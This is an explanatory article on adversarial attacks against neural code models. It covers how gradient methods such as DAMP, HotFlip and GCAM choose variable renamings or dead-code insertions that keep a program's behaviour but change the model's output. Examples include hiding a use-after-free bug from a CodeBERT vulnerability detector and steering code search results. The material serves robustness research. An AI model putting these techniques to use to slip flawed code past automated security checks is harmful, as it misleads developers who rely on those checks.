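# Adversarial attacks on source code models and the recovery of valid programs from perturbed representations

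## How code models represent programs and what an attack on them is

A neural model of code is a neural network trained on large collections of source code to predict properties of programs outside its training data, such as what a function does, whether it contains a security hole, or whether two functions do the same job. An adversarial attack on such a model is a search for a small rewrite of a program that preserves the program's behaviour but causes the model to make a wrong prediction. Researchers borrowed the mathematics of these attacks from image recognition. Most of the difficulty in applying it to code arises because program text, unlike an image, cannot change by a tiny amount.

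*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) illustrates its attack with a short Java method that bubble-sorts a list of integers called `array`. The method compares neighbouring elements, swaps any pair in the wrong order, and repeats until a pass produces no swap. Its name, `f1`, doesn't indicate what it does. The model code2vec, which predicts a method's name from its body, gives "sort" a probability of 98.54%.

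### From text to vectors

The method starts as a string of characters. A lexer, which is also the first stage of a compiler, splits the string into tokens. The line `int temp = array[j];` yields eight tokens: the keyword `int`, the identifiers `temp`, `array` and `j`, an equals sign, two square brackets and a semicolon. The identifiers are names the programmer chose, and Java would accept almost any others in their place.

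A parser then arranges the tokens in an abstract syntax tree, which records how they nest. *code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2018) defines the tree as a set of inner nodes, one of which is the root, a set of leaves, a function that lists each inner node's children, and a function that assigns each leaf its value. For the line above, the top node is a variable declaration. Its children are the type `int`, the name `temp` and an array access, which has the children `array` and `j`. The tree omits the brackets and the semicolon because its shape makes them redundant.

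code2vec works from this tree. It takes pairs of leaves and, for each pair, records the two values and the route through the tree that connects them. Alon and colleagues' term for such a triple is a path-context. The statement `x = 7;` gives one made up of `x`, `7`, and a path that climbs from a name to an assignment and descends to an integer literal. The identifier `array` occurs nine times in the sorting method, so it turns up in a great many of the method's path-contexts, and one change of name alters all of them together.

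A network computes with numbers, so each token needs a numerical form. The developer fixes a vocabulary and gives every token in it a position. A token's one-hot vector v is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at that token's position and 0 everywhere else. The model also holds a matrix E with one row per token, and the row is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the token in all later computation. The lookup is the product

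e = Eᵀv

Because v contains a single 1, the product is a single row of E. A toy vocabulary might have three names, `array`, `temp` and `ttypes`, with two-number embeddings (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (−0.4, 0.5). The one-hot vector of `array` is (1, 0, 0), so the lookup returns (0.2, 0.9). In code2vec, each row has 128 numbers. They start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

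After the lookup, code2vec joins the embeddings of the two leaves to an embedding of the path, gives each path-context a learned weight, and averages the results into one vector for the whole method. It compares this vector with a learned vector for every candidate name and turns the scores into probabilities. These steps are all smooth, so a slight change to the embedding of `array` would cause a slight change in the probability of "sort", and anyone with the model's weights can calculate that change in advance.

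Alon and colleagues also measured how much the trained model depends on each part of its input by replacing parts with an "unknown" symbol at test time. The full model's F1 score, which penalizes both missing and extra words in the predicted name, was 58.4. It fell to 40.6 without the paths and to 12.3 without the leaf values. Leaf values include keywords and literals as well as identifiers, so the drop overstates what names alone contribute. It still suggests that an attacker who controls the names can change much of the information the model relies on.

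### Whole names, pieces of names, characters

What an attacker can do with a name depends on how the model encodes names. Programmers constantly invent new ones, so designers have had to compromise on the encoding. Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues (2020), in *Big Code != Big Vocabulary*, counted 11.6 million distinct words in a corpus of more than 13,000 Java projects. Even a vocabulary containing all of them missed over 40% of the distinct words in the test projects. A more manageable vocabulary of the 75,000 most frequent words missed close to 80%.

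A model with a whole-name vocabulary, such as code2vec, replaces every name outside its list with a single "unknown" token. This gives the attacker a finite set of distinct choices, because each name on the list has its own embedding and all other names share one. Many of the available names are also rare. In the full Java vocabulary, 83% of the words occurred ten times or fewer. Karampatsis and colleagues cite evidence that the embeddings of rare words stay close to their random starting values because training seldom updates them. An attacker looking for a name with an odd effect on the model can therefore try many names with poorly trained embeddings.

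Subword models split names into smaller units. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit, so frequent words stay whole and rare ones are split. The model can therefore represent any name, and an attacker can use names that nobody has used before. But a name may occupy several vectors, and a replacement that splits into more or fewer pieces than the original shifts everything after it in the sequence. The pieces also may not match the grammar of the programming language. *TokDrift* (2025) reports tests of nine large language models for code on bug fixing, summarisation and translation. Rewrites that kept a program's meaning and changed only how it split into subwords affected every model, and the problem persisted in larger ones.

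Character-level models compute a name's vector from its letters, so an attacker can change the name one letter at a time into any string. Yefet and colleagues, for example, arrived at the name `scsqbhj` when attacking such a model.

### The models and their tasks

Three families of models recur in the literature on attacks, all of them old by the standards of 2026. Graph networks for code date from 2017, when *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) added edges to the syntax tree, such as those linking each use of a variable to the place where the program last wrote to it. code2vec followed in 2018. CodeBERT (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) treats code as a plain sequence of tokens and feeds it to a Transformer, the architecture that also underlies today's large language models. It was trained on six programming languages and has 125 million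 parameters, while current general-purpose models often have billions.

*A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2022) tested Transformers on Java and Python programs rewritten in dozens of ways that preserved their behaviour. Transformers with access to the syntax tree were more robust to most of the rewrites than those with only the token sequence. Changing identifiers and inserting or deleting statements harmed both kinds of model the most.

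Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 studies of this kind. CodeBERT was the most frequent subject, with 15 studies, and code2vec appeared in ten. The tasks were these:

- Method-name prediction, as in the sorting example, appeared in 29% of the studies.
- Clone detection, in which the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing, also appeared in 29%.
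- Code summarisation, where the model writes a sentence in English about what a function does, appeared in 18%.
- Vulnerability detection, usually a yes-or-no verdict on whether a function has a security flaw, appeared in 13.5%.
- Code search, in which the model ranks code by how well it fits a query in ordinary language, appeared in 6.5%.

Several attacks on graph networks target wrong-variable detection. The model is given a program with one variable blanked out and must pick the right one from all the variables that would compile there. Allamanis and colleagues introduced the task, and their best model chose correctly 85.5% of the time. In RavenDB, an open-source database, it found a line that checked the variable `clazz` a second time where the programmer had meant to check `first`. Because such a line compiles, a mistaken model could let the bug through.

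The harm an attack can do varies widely between tasks. A wrong method name is a nuisance, but a vulnerability detector that a developer can evade is a security problem. Yefet and colleagues point out that an attacker could also manipulate a code search engine to steer programmers towards a library of the attacker's choosing.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong answer although the right answer has not changed. Attacks on code usually keep the right answer the same by preserving the program's behaviour, so a function that sorted still sorts and a function with a flaw still has it. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code Understanding*, give the example of a function from a multimedia library written in C. The function can return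 a pointer to memory that it has already released, and CodeBERT correctly flags a defect. Renaming two parameters, `nbits` to `mp3` and `inverse` to `CPUArchState`, changes the model's prediction to "no defect", although the bug is still there.

Software engineers often study the same phenomenon under the name metamorphic testing. It appeals to them because the model's answers before and after the rewrite should agree, so the tester doesn't need an expert to label the new program. Asgari and colleagues complain that the activity's many names have fragmented the literature.

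A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand. For example, Yefet and colleagues got the model to predict the label "contains" for the sorting method by renaming `array` to `ttypes`. Formally, suppose a model M maps a program P to the correct answer y. The attacker looks for an equivalent program P′ such that M(P′) ≠ y in a non-targeted attack, or M(P′) = y_bad, for a chosen wrong answer y_bad, in a targeted one.

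Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit programs and observe the outputs, which may be full probabilities or just a label. A black-box attacker can still use gradients by training an imitation on the original model's outputs, attacking the imitation, and trying the resulting programs on the original.

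### A gradient step on an image, and on a token

Training a network means defining a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the model with weights θ gives the correct answer y a low probability on input x. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the direction in which to adjust them, and training takes many small steps that lower the loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input. In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the attacker sets

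x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Each pixel's value changes by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. A targeted attack replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label.

In their best-known demonstration, ε was .007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record and is too small for a person to notice. The attack works because the effects of these small changes add up across many inputs. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of 100,000 inputs, with weights of average size 0.01. If every input moves by .007 in the unfavourable direction, the sum shifts by 100,000 × 0.01 × .007 = 7.

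FGSM takes one step and can miss worse inputs nearby. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many smaller steps of size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves a point that has left S, the set of changes the attacker may make, back to the nearest permitted point. For images, S usually allows each pixel to differ from the original by at most ε, and projection clips any larger difference to that limit. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which led them to conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. PGD was still the standard benchmark attack on image models according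 to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

Pixels are discrete too. An 8-bit channel has 256 levels, and the attacker must round to one of them before saving the file. But the levels are ordered and close together, so rounding has almost no effect on the attack. The tokens in a vocabulary have no such order. If `array` is entry 4,017, entry 4,018 may be any word, and entry 4,017.3 does not exist. The derivative of the loss with respect to an entry number is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to choose a replacement token. A token change also can't be too small to notice, since a reader can see every edit to a program.

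The one-hot vector and the embedding do have useful gradients, so an attacker can take the step there. Suppose the step turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0, 0.5) in the toy vocabulary. The product Eᵀv is then (−0.1, 0.7), halfway between `array` and `ttypes`. The network can process this vector and may well predict "contains", but the vector doesn't correspond to any name a programmer could type.

Clipping does not help with code, because the permitted set S has to consist of programs that compile and behave as the original does, and projection would mean finding one of them near the perturbed vector. The line `int temp = array[j];` has eight tokens. A vocabulary of 75,000 offers about 10³⁹ ways to fill eight positions, and a Java compiler would reject nearly all of them. With 128 numbers per token, each of these sequences is an isolated point in a continuous space of 1,024 dimensions. The network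 can process any point in that space, but only a few points correspond to programs, and fewer still to programs that behave as the original does.

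## Choosing a new variable name by gradient

Yefet and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by changing only the name of a single local variable or parameter. Their attack, DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), uses the gradient to rank possible new names, then writes a highly ranked one into the program and runs the model on the result. The attacker uses the perturbed vector only to rank names, and so doesn't need to find a program that matches it.

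### HotFlip, a forerunner

The same kind of ranking appeared two years earlier in attacks on text classifiers. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a model that sorted news articles by topic and read them letter by letter. Each letter has a one-hot vector x over the alphabet. Replacing the letter a with the letter b moves the 1 in that vector from one position to another, so to a first approximation the loss changes by

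∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. To get the exact changes, the attacker would have to run the network once for each replacement. In one example, the model classified an article about the Soweto township as "World" with 57% confidence. After Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "mood" to "mooP", the model classified it as "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

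Ebrahimi and colleagues changed up to a tenth of the characters in each article and fooled the model on more than 90% of the articles, even when they counted only wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 0.9. Replacing whole words was much harder because a new word can change the right answer, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. They therefore accepted only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and left very common words alone. Under these rules they found 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly.

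An attacker can choose a new variable name from the whole vocabulary, apart from reserved words and names already in use, because the name does not affect what the program does.

### A score for every name

In practice, neural network software stores each token as an index and looks up the matching row of the embedding matrix E, which gives the attacker no useful gradient. DAMP therefore goes back to the product e = Eᵀv, which the attacker can differentiate with respect to v. Researchers still use this substitution, for example in *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model.

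The gradient on the one-hot vector has a simple form. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding e. A small change dv in the one-hot vector changes the embedding by Eᵀdv. The loss then changes by g · (Eᵀdv), which equals (Eg) · dv. Therefore

∇ᵥJ = E g

Each row of E is the embedding of one name, so each entry of this gradient is the dot product of one name's embedding with g, which is that name's score. A single backward pass gives g, and one matrix multiplication then scores the whole vocabulary. An early version of the code that Yefet and colleagues released restricts the attacker to 100,000 of code2vec's 1.3 million tokens. Each embedding has 128 numbers, so scoring these tokens takes 12.8 million multiplications, far less computation than running the network 100,000 times.

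DAMP then takes a step of size η on v. As in an attack on an image, a non-targeted attack adds the gradient:

v′ = v + η ∇ᵥJ(θ, P, y)

A targeted attack subtracts the gradient for the chosen wrong answer:

v′ = v − η ∇ᵥJ(θ, P, y_bad)

The result v′ is no longer one-hot. Yefet and colleagues describe it as a distribution over names, although its entries can be negative and need not add up to 1. DAMP picks the name with the largest entry (the argmax). One could instead take the step on the embedding and pick the name with the nearest embedding, but Yefet and colleagues object that this name may not be the one that best follows the gradient.

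Suppose the vocabulary has four names, the variable is currently called `sum`, and the gradient g of the loss for the correct answer is (−0.5, 1). A non-targeted step then gives these values:

| Name | Embedding | Score | Entry in v′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sum` | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 1 − 0.5η |
| `idx` | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.2η |
| `tmp` | (−1, 0.5) | 1 | η |
| `data` | (0, 2) | 2 | 2η |

The score of `idx`, for instance, is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. `data` has the highest score. If the step is very small, `sum` still has the largest entry because it started at 1, and the argmax returns the variable's current name. `data` overtakes `sum` when 2η > 1 − 0.5η, that is, when η > 0.4, and every larger step gives the same choice. In an attack on an image, by contrast, the step size determines how far each pixel moves.

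As in HotFlip, the estimated change in loss from renaming a variable is the new name's score minus the old name's. Renaming `sum` to `data` should raise the loss by 2 − (−0.5) = 2.5. The estimates for `tmp` and `idx` are 1.5 and 0.7.

If (−0.5, 1) were instead the gradient of the loss for a target label, the signs would reverse. The entry for `sum` would be 1 + 0.5η and the other three would be negative, so the argmax would return `sum` at any step size. By the estimate, all three alternatives would make the target label less likely, so the attacker would do better to try another variable.

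### One variable, many occurrences

A variable usually occurs several times, and the loss can respond differently to each occurrence. Let g₁, g₂, …, g_K be the gradients with respect to the K copies of the embedding that the network uses. All the copies come from the same one-hot vector, so a change in v alters every one of them, and the effects on the loss add up:

∇ᵥJ = E (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

The code2vec model of Alon and colleagues looks up a name separately for each path-context it appears in, so there can be many more copies than occurrences. The released code allows up to 200 path-contexts per method, so the sum for one variable can have hundreds of terms.

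Suppose that `sum` occurs twice, with gradients (−0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), which add up to the example's (−0.5, 1). An attacker who treated the occurrences separately would choose `tmp` for the first, where it scores 0.95 against 0.6 for `data`, and `data` for the second, where it scores 1.4 against 0.05. The variable would then have two names, and the program would probably no longer compile. If the attacker adds the gradients first, `data` scores 2 and `tmp` scores 1, so `data` is the best single name for both places by this estimate.

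DAMP then checks that no other variable already uses the new name and replaces the old name with it at every occurrence. It then runs the model on the renamed program to see whether the attack succeeded.

### Errors in the ranking

This last check matters because the score is a first-order estimate, which assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate as at the current name's embedding. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which covers attacks on language models, notes that such an estimate is most accurate close to the starting point, and a new name's embedding may be far from the current one.

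Suppose that, for these four names, the loss curves so that the true change is the estimate minus half the squared distance between the two embeddings. The squared distance from `sum` to `data` is 5, so the true change is 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, and the renaming achieves nothing. For `tmp` it is 1.5 − 2.125 = −0.625, so this renaming makes the model more confident in the right answer. `idx` is much closer to `sum`, and its true change is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. `idx` would therefore be the best choice, even though it has the lowest estimate.

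*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compares the gradient's ranking of replacement tokens with their ranking by true effect, in attacks on models that retrieve text passages. The best token ranked first by gradient only 9% of the time, and in the top ten 58% of the time. Code models may behave differently, but the gradient calculation is the same.

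The length of an embedding also affects the ranking, because a dot product grows with length. In the example, `data` has an embedding of length 2. If the length were 1, its score would be 1, no better than that of `tmp`. *STRATA* (2020) reports that in models of code the length depends on how often a token occurs in the training data. Rare and extremely common tokens have short embeddings, and frequent tokens between these extremes have long ones. A gradient ranking may therefore tend to pass over rare names, even though their poorly trained embeddings might make them attractive to an attacker. *STRATA* also uses this pattern in an attack that chooses names without computing gradients.

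An attacker can compensate for errors in the ranking by testing more names. *White-to-Black* (2019) describes a variant of HotFlip that uses the gradient to discard unpromising changes and then runs the model on many of the rest. DAMP similarly tests multiple names, using a breadth-first search. The search's width is the number of top-ranked names it tries at each step, and its depth is the number of steps. After each unsuccessful renaming, DAMP computes the gradient at the new name and ranks the vocabulary again.

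For code2vec, Yefet and colleagues set both width and depth to 2. DAMP tries the two names ranked highest by gradient, then the two ranked highest starting from each of those, so it tests at most six renamed programs. The final program still differs from the original in the name of only one variable. According to Su and colleagues' measurements, a width of 2 will often miss the best name, but any name that changes the model's answer is enough. The search may not find such a name, and one may not exist.

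### Results on code2vec

Yefet and colleagues tested DAMP on a code2vec model trained by its original developers, using Java methods from 300 projects that were not in its training data. They kept only methods that had at least one local variable or parameter and that the model named correctly, so the model's accuracy before the attack was 100%. They report robustness, the percentage of predictions for which the attack fails.

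The non-targeted attack left 6% of predictions unchanged, a success rate of 94%. Replacing the variable's name with random names from the vocabulary, with the same number of attempts, left 34.10% unchanged. The gradient therefore accounts for about 28 percentage points of the attack's success, and the rest reflects how heavily code2vec depends on names in general. DAMP can also choose a name for a newly declared variable that the program never uses, but this was less effective, leaving 21.83% of predictions unchanged.

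Targeted attacks were much harder. Yefet and colleagues drew ten target labels at random from those that occurred at least 10,000 times in the training data. A prediction counted as surviving unless it changed to the target, even if it changed to some other wrong label. They compared DAMP with two simpler ways of choosing a name. One was to rename the variable to the target label itself or to a name with a nearby embedding. The other, which they call TFIDF, is a word-frequency baseline that gives each variable name v the score

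(occurrences of v in methods labelled y_bad) / (all occurrences of v)

and picks the names with the highest scores. It needs the training data but no gradients. The table gives the percentage of predictions that survived each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Target label | Target label as name | Word frequency | DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mergeFrom` | 72.79 | 9.01 | 10.39 |
| `init` | 84.47 | 74.33 | 48.44 |
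| `run` | 95.11 | 40.92 | 51.52 |
| `load` | 86.75 | 85.46 | 55.65 |
| `remove` | 84.94 | 84.83 | 63.15 |
| `add` | 92.88 | 86.72 | 68.60 |
| `value` | 99.77 | 71.81 | 76.75 |
| `size` | 99.47 | 77.91 | 78.27 |
| `isEmpty` | 88.61 | 98.11 | 79.04 |
| `clear` | 89.56 | 89.00 | 82.80 |

The success rate of targeted attacks depends heavily on which wrong label the attacker wants. The paper's summary gives a rate of "up to 89%", but only `mergeFrom` reached that figure. The rate for `clear` was about 17%, and the average over the ten labels was about 39%.

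The word-frequency baseline did better than DAMP on four of the ten targets: `mergeFrom`, `run`, `value` and `size`. Its lead was mostly small, though it exceeded ten percentage points for `run`. The baseline's formula gives high scores to names that occur almost exclusively under one label, so a name that occurred only once in training, in a method with the target label, gets the maximum score of 1. For some labels, an attacker who knows which names go with which label can do as well as one with full access to the model. The gradient helps much more for other labels, such as `isEmpty`, where DAMP changed 21% of predictions and the baseline changed fewer than 2%.

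Some of the names that DAMP found have an obvious connection with the target. DAMP renamed the loop variable `elem` to `upperhexdigits` to make code2vec predict "escape" for a method that searches a list, and it renamed `array` to `orderedlist` to make code2vec predict "sort" for a method that counts matches. Other choices are harder to explain, such as renaming `array` to `mstyleids` in a sorting method, which produced "get" with a probability of 99.99%. Yefet and colleagues found that, with a few exceptions, a renaming or insertion that worked on one program didn't work on others, so the attacker usually needs a new search for each program.

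### Character-level names and graph networks

Yefet and colleagues also attacked two graph networks trained to detect wrong variables in C# programs, the gated graph neural network (GGNN) of Allamanis and colleagues and the later GNN-FiLM. Both are character-level models, so they have no embedding matrix with one row per name. DAMP therefore works on the characters, as HotFlip does. Each character in the name has a one-hot vector over the alphabet, and the gradient gives a score for every possible replacement.

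The attacker is not allowed to rename the correct variable or the wrong one that the model is meant to choose. In one program, GGNN correctly filled a blank in the method `Equals` with the field `DestinationType`. When Yefet and colleagues renamed the local variable `destination` to `scsqbhj` in a different method, the model chose `SourceType` instead.

Both networks were more robust than code2vec. In the non-targeted attack, 57.99% of GGNN's predictions and 83.55% of GNN-FiLM's survived, even though DAMP took up to three steps against GGNN and up to ten against GNN-FiLM. In the targeted attack, the figures were 69.00% and 87.62%. The two attacks' results differ little here because the model chooses among at most a handful of variables, so a wrong answer has a good chance of being the target. The gradient still clearly helped the attacks. When Yefet and colleagues changed the characters at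 random with the same number of attempts, more than 95% of predictions survived in every case.

They offer three reasons why code2vec is more vulnerable than the graph networks. First, code2vec is shallower, while GGNN passes information along the edges of its graph six times and GNN-FiLM ten times. Second, code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names, so it has many more possible wrong answers than a model that chooses among two to five variables. Third, it has about 350 million trainable parameters, compared with about 1.6 million and 11.5 million for the graph networks, which they think gives it a more complex loss surface.

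No experiment separates these explanations. The models also differ in programming language, in how they encode names and in which variables the attacker may rename. The third explanation looks the weakest, because GNN-FiLM is apparently the larger of the two graph networks and was the more robust. Yefet and colleagues suggest that GNN-FiLM resists attack better because the information it passes along an edge depends on the nodes at both ends, whereas in GGNN it depends only on the sending node. GNN-FiLM might then rely more on the program's structure and less on any single name.

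### Subword models

DAMP's original targets have either one vector per name or one per character, while CodeBERT and most later models split names into subwords. Subword models also look up their tokens in an embedding matrix, so the attacker can make the same substitution and get the same kind of score. The practical obstacle is that one name may consist of several tokens. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) overstates the limitation when it says that DAMP works only on models with one-hot encoding and so cannot attack CodeBERT and similar models.

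*Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by replacing the pieces of a name one at a time. Its attack makes an unrelated function look relevant to a search query by increasing the similarity between the model's vectors for the query and the function. For each piece of a name, the attack adds up the gradients everywhere the piece occurs as part of that name, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the new and old embeddings. This is the same calculation as in DAMP, with similarity in place of the loss. Unlike DAMP, the attack renames many identifiers at once, including functions, and favours tokens that resemble words in the query.

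Wang and colleagues adapted DAMP to code search as a baseline and ran it on OASIS, a code-search model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 1,000 pairs of queries and unrelated functions, DAMP raised the cosine similarity in 978 cases, by an average of 0.10. Their own attack, computed on the much smaller model CodeT5+ and then applied to OASIS, raised it in 999 cases, by an average of 0.19. The functions DAMP altered to fool OASIS also scored as more similar to the query on three other models. Yefet and colleagues had found no significant evidence of such transfer between their two graph networks.

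Wang and colleagues also ran their attack without the gradient, choosing tokens only by their resemblance to the query. On CodeT5+, the average gain in similarity fell from 0.39 to 0.31. About four fifths of the effect remained because this simple rule already exploits much of the model's dependence on names.

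## Turning a perturbed embedding back into a token

DAMP converts the perturbed embedding to a real name after every gradient step. An attacker can instead move the embedding freely for as many steps as needed and look for a real name only at the end, which is closer to PGD on images. The attacker can then take small gradient steps and adjust several tokens at once, without having to jump from one real name to another at each step.

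The usual way back is nearest-neighbour rounding. Let e be the variable's current embedding, g the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and η the step size. After one step the attacker has

e′ = e + ηg

and chooses the name b whose embedding e_b has the smallest squared distance ‖e′ − e_b‖² from this point. As Yefet and colleagues warn, this may not be the name that the gradient favours, and the four names from the preceding section show how the two choices can differ.

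### How the step size decides the name

The variable is again called `sum`, with embedding (1, 0), and the gradient is (−0.5, 1). The table gives the squared distance from the perturbed vector to each name's embedding.

| Step size | Perturbed vector | `sum` | `idx` | `tmp` | `data` | Nearest name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.95, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.27 | 3.96 | 4.51 | `sum` |
| 0.5 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.31 | 0.01 | 3.06 | 2.81 | `idx` |
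| 3 | (−0.5, 3) | 11.25 | 7.45 | 6.50 | 1.25 | `data` |

The same gradient leads to three different results, the first of which leaves the program unchanged. In contrast, with DAMP's one-hot score, every step larger than 0.4 gives `data`.

Expanding the squared distance explains the difference:

‖e + ηg − e_b‖² = ‖e + ηg‖² − 2η(g · e_b) − 2(e · e_b) + ‖e_b‖²

The first term is the same for every name, so rounding picks the name with the largest value of

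η(g · e_b) + e · e_b − ½‖e_b‖²

Here g · e_b is the gradient score from the preceding section. The term e · e_b favours names that resemble the old one, and the last term penalises long embeddings. For the four names, the total is 0.5 − 0.5η for `sum`, 0.3 + 0.2η for `idx`, η − 1.625 for `tmp` and 2η − 2 for `data`. So `sum` has the highest total up to a step size of about 0.29, `idx` from there to about 1.28, and `data` beyond that, which means `tmp` is never chosen.

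The gradient score dominates only when η is large, and the perturbed vector may then be far from any name's embedding. At η = 10 the vector is (−4, 10), almost 9 units from `data`, so the model's response to it is little evidence of how the model responds to `data`.

The preference for nearby names can also help the attacker. Rearranged, the rule picks the name with the largest value of

g · (e_b − e) − ‖e_b − e‖² / 2η

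This is the estimated change in loss minus a penalty for distance, and the estimate is least reliable for distant names. In the curved-loss example from the preceding section, the true change was the estimate minus half the squared distance, which is this formula with η = 1. Rounding at that step size returns `idx`, the best of the four names, while DAMP's score picks `data`, which doesn't raise the loss. An attacker doesn't know the curvature of a real loss in advance, so the practical approach is to try several step sizes and run the model on the name each one returns.

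### Steps that round back to the original

A vector moving in a straight line from one token's embedding to another's has to pass the halfway point before it rounds to the new token. Researchers usually take steps much shorter than half that distance.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the distances between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. It measures distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The closest pair of tokens is 0.030 apart, so a vector would need to move at least 0.015 by this measure to round to a different token. The median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The perturbations in the paper are only 0.001 to 0.002.

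Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) rounded perturbed embeddings back to tokens in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*. Using a language model with 3 billion parameters, they applied one PGD step to the input embeddings for six text tasks, then replaced each vector with the token most similar in direction. No token changed in any task. The perturbation limit of 0.1 applied to the whole input, so each token moved by less than 0.01 on average.

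Such small perturbations can still do a lot of damage before rounding. When Liu and colleagues ran a PGD attack on the input embeddings of a model they had trained on the six tasks in turn, its average score fell from 53.15 to 32.34. The two experiments' figures come from runs that differ in some settings, but they suggest that an attack can badly disrupt a model even when all the perturbed vectors round back to the original text.

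### Why success before rounding proves little

A larger step reaches a new token, but the loss at that token may be much lower than at the perturbed vector. In the curved-loss example, suppose the model's prediction changes only if the loss rises by at least 0.6. A step of size 1 gives the vector (0.5, 1), where the loss has risen by 1.25 − 0.625 = 0.625, so the attack succeeds on the vector. But no name in the vocabulary raises the loss enough. The nearest, `idx`, raises it by only 0.5, `data` leaves it unchanged, and `tmp` lowers it.

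The embeddings of real names are among the vectors that the attacker can reach, so the highest loss over all vectors is an upper limit on the loss that any name can produce. If the best vector failed, no new name for that variable could succeed. A successful vector, however, doesn't guarantee that a successful name exists. In practice, it is also hard to show that the best vector fails, because gradient steps may miss it.

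### Rounding instructions in compiled programs

Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues measured this gap on compiled code in *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023). They attacked SAFE, GMN and Gemini (an older graph network, not Google's model), three models that score from 0 to 1 how likely two machine-code functions are to come from the same source code. A targeted attack had to raise the score between a function and a chosen different function to at least 0.8, and an untargeted attack had to lower the score between a function and its own altered copy to 0.5 or less.

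The white-box attack GCAM (Gradient-guided Code Addition Method) inserts blocks of instructions behind a condition that is never true, so the blocks never run and the function behaves as before. GCAM uses gradients to choose the blocks' contents, and the procedure depends on the model under attack. SAFE has an embedding for each instruction. Each inserted block starts with four random real instructions, and GCAM moves their embeddings along the gradient and rounds each one to the nearest embedding of a real instruction. GMN and Gemini instead count how many instructions of each kind a block contains, with 200 kinds for GMN and five for Gemini. GCAM treats these counts as real numbers, forbids negative values, and rounds to whole numbers at the end.

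Capozzi and colleagues compared GCAM with their own black-box attack, Spatial Greedy, which uses only the similarity scores. At each step, it tests every instruction in a list of 400 candidates at every permitted position and usually inserts the best one. The list then changes to a mix of random instructions and instructions close to those that worked, as measured in a separately trained embedding. Every candidate is a real instruction, so Spatial Greedy doesn't need to round a perturbed embedding to the nearest one.

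The table gives the success rates in percent at each attack's best setting, with randomly paired functions for the targeted attacks.

| Model | Targeted, GCAM | Targeted, Spatial Greedy | Untargeted, GCAM | Untargeted, Spatial Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 31.60 | 27.54 | 39.52 | 53.89 |
| GMN | 38.32 | 59.68 | 84.63 | 91.62 |
| SAFE | 21.76 | 60.68 | 88.42 | 90.62 |

GCAM has full access to the model but still loses five of the six comparisons. It also inserts more code. For example, its successful targeted attacks on GMN added about 350 instructions on average, compared with 28 for Spatial Greedy.

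The results depend on the choice of functions. When Capozzi and colleagues paired functions of similar length, GCAM did better than Spatial Greedy in targeted attacks on Gemini (36.60% against 21.96%) and GMN (55.89% against 51.68%), but remained far behind on SAFE (27.35% against 83.43%). Instruction counts are ordered, like the brightness levels of a pixel, so rounding 3.4 instructions to 3 is a small change. GCAM may do so badly on SAFE because instruction embeddings lack this order, although the models differ in many other ways.

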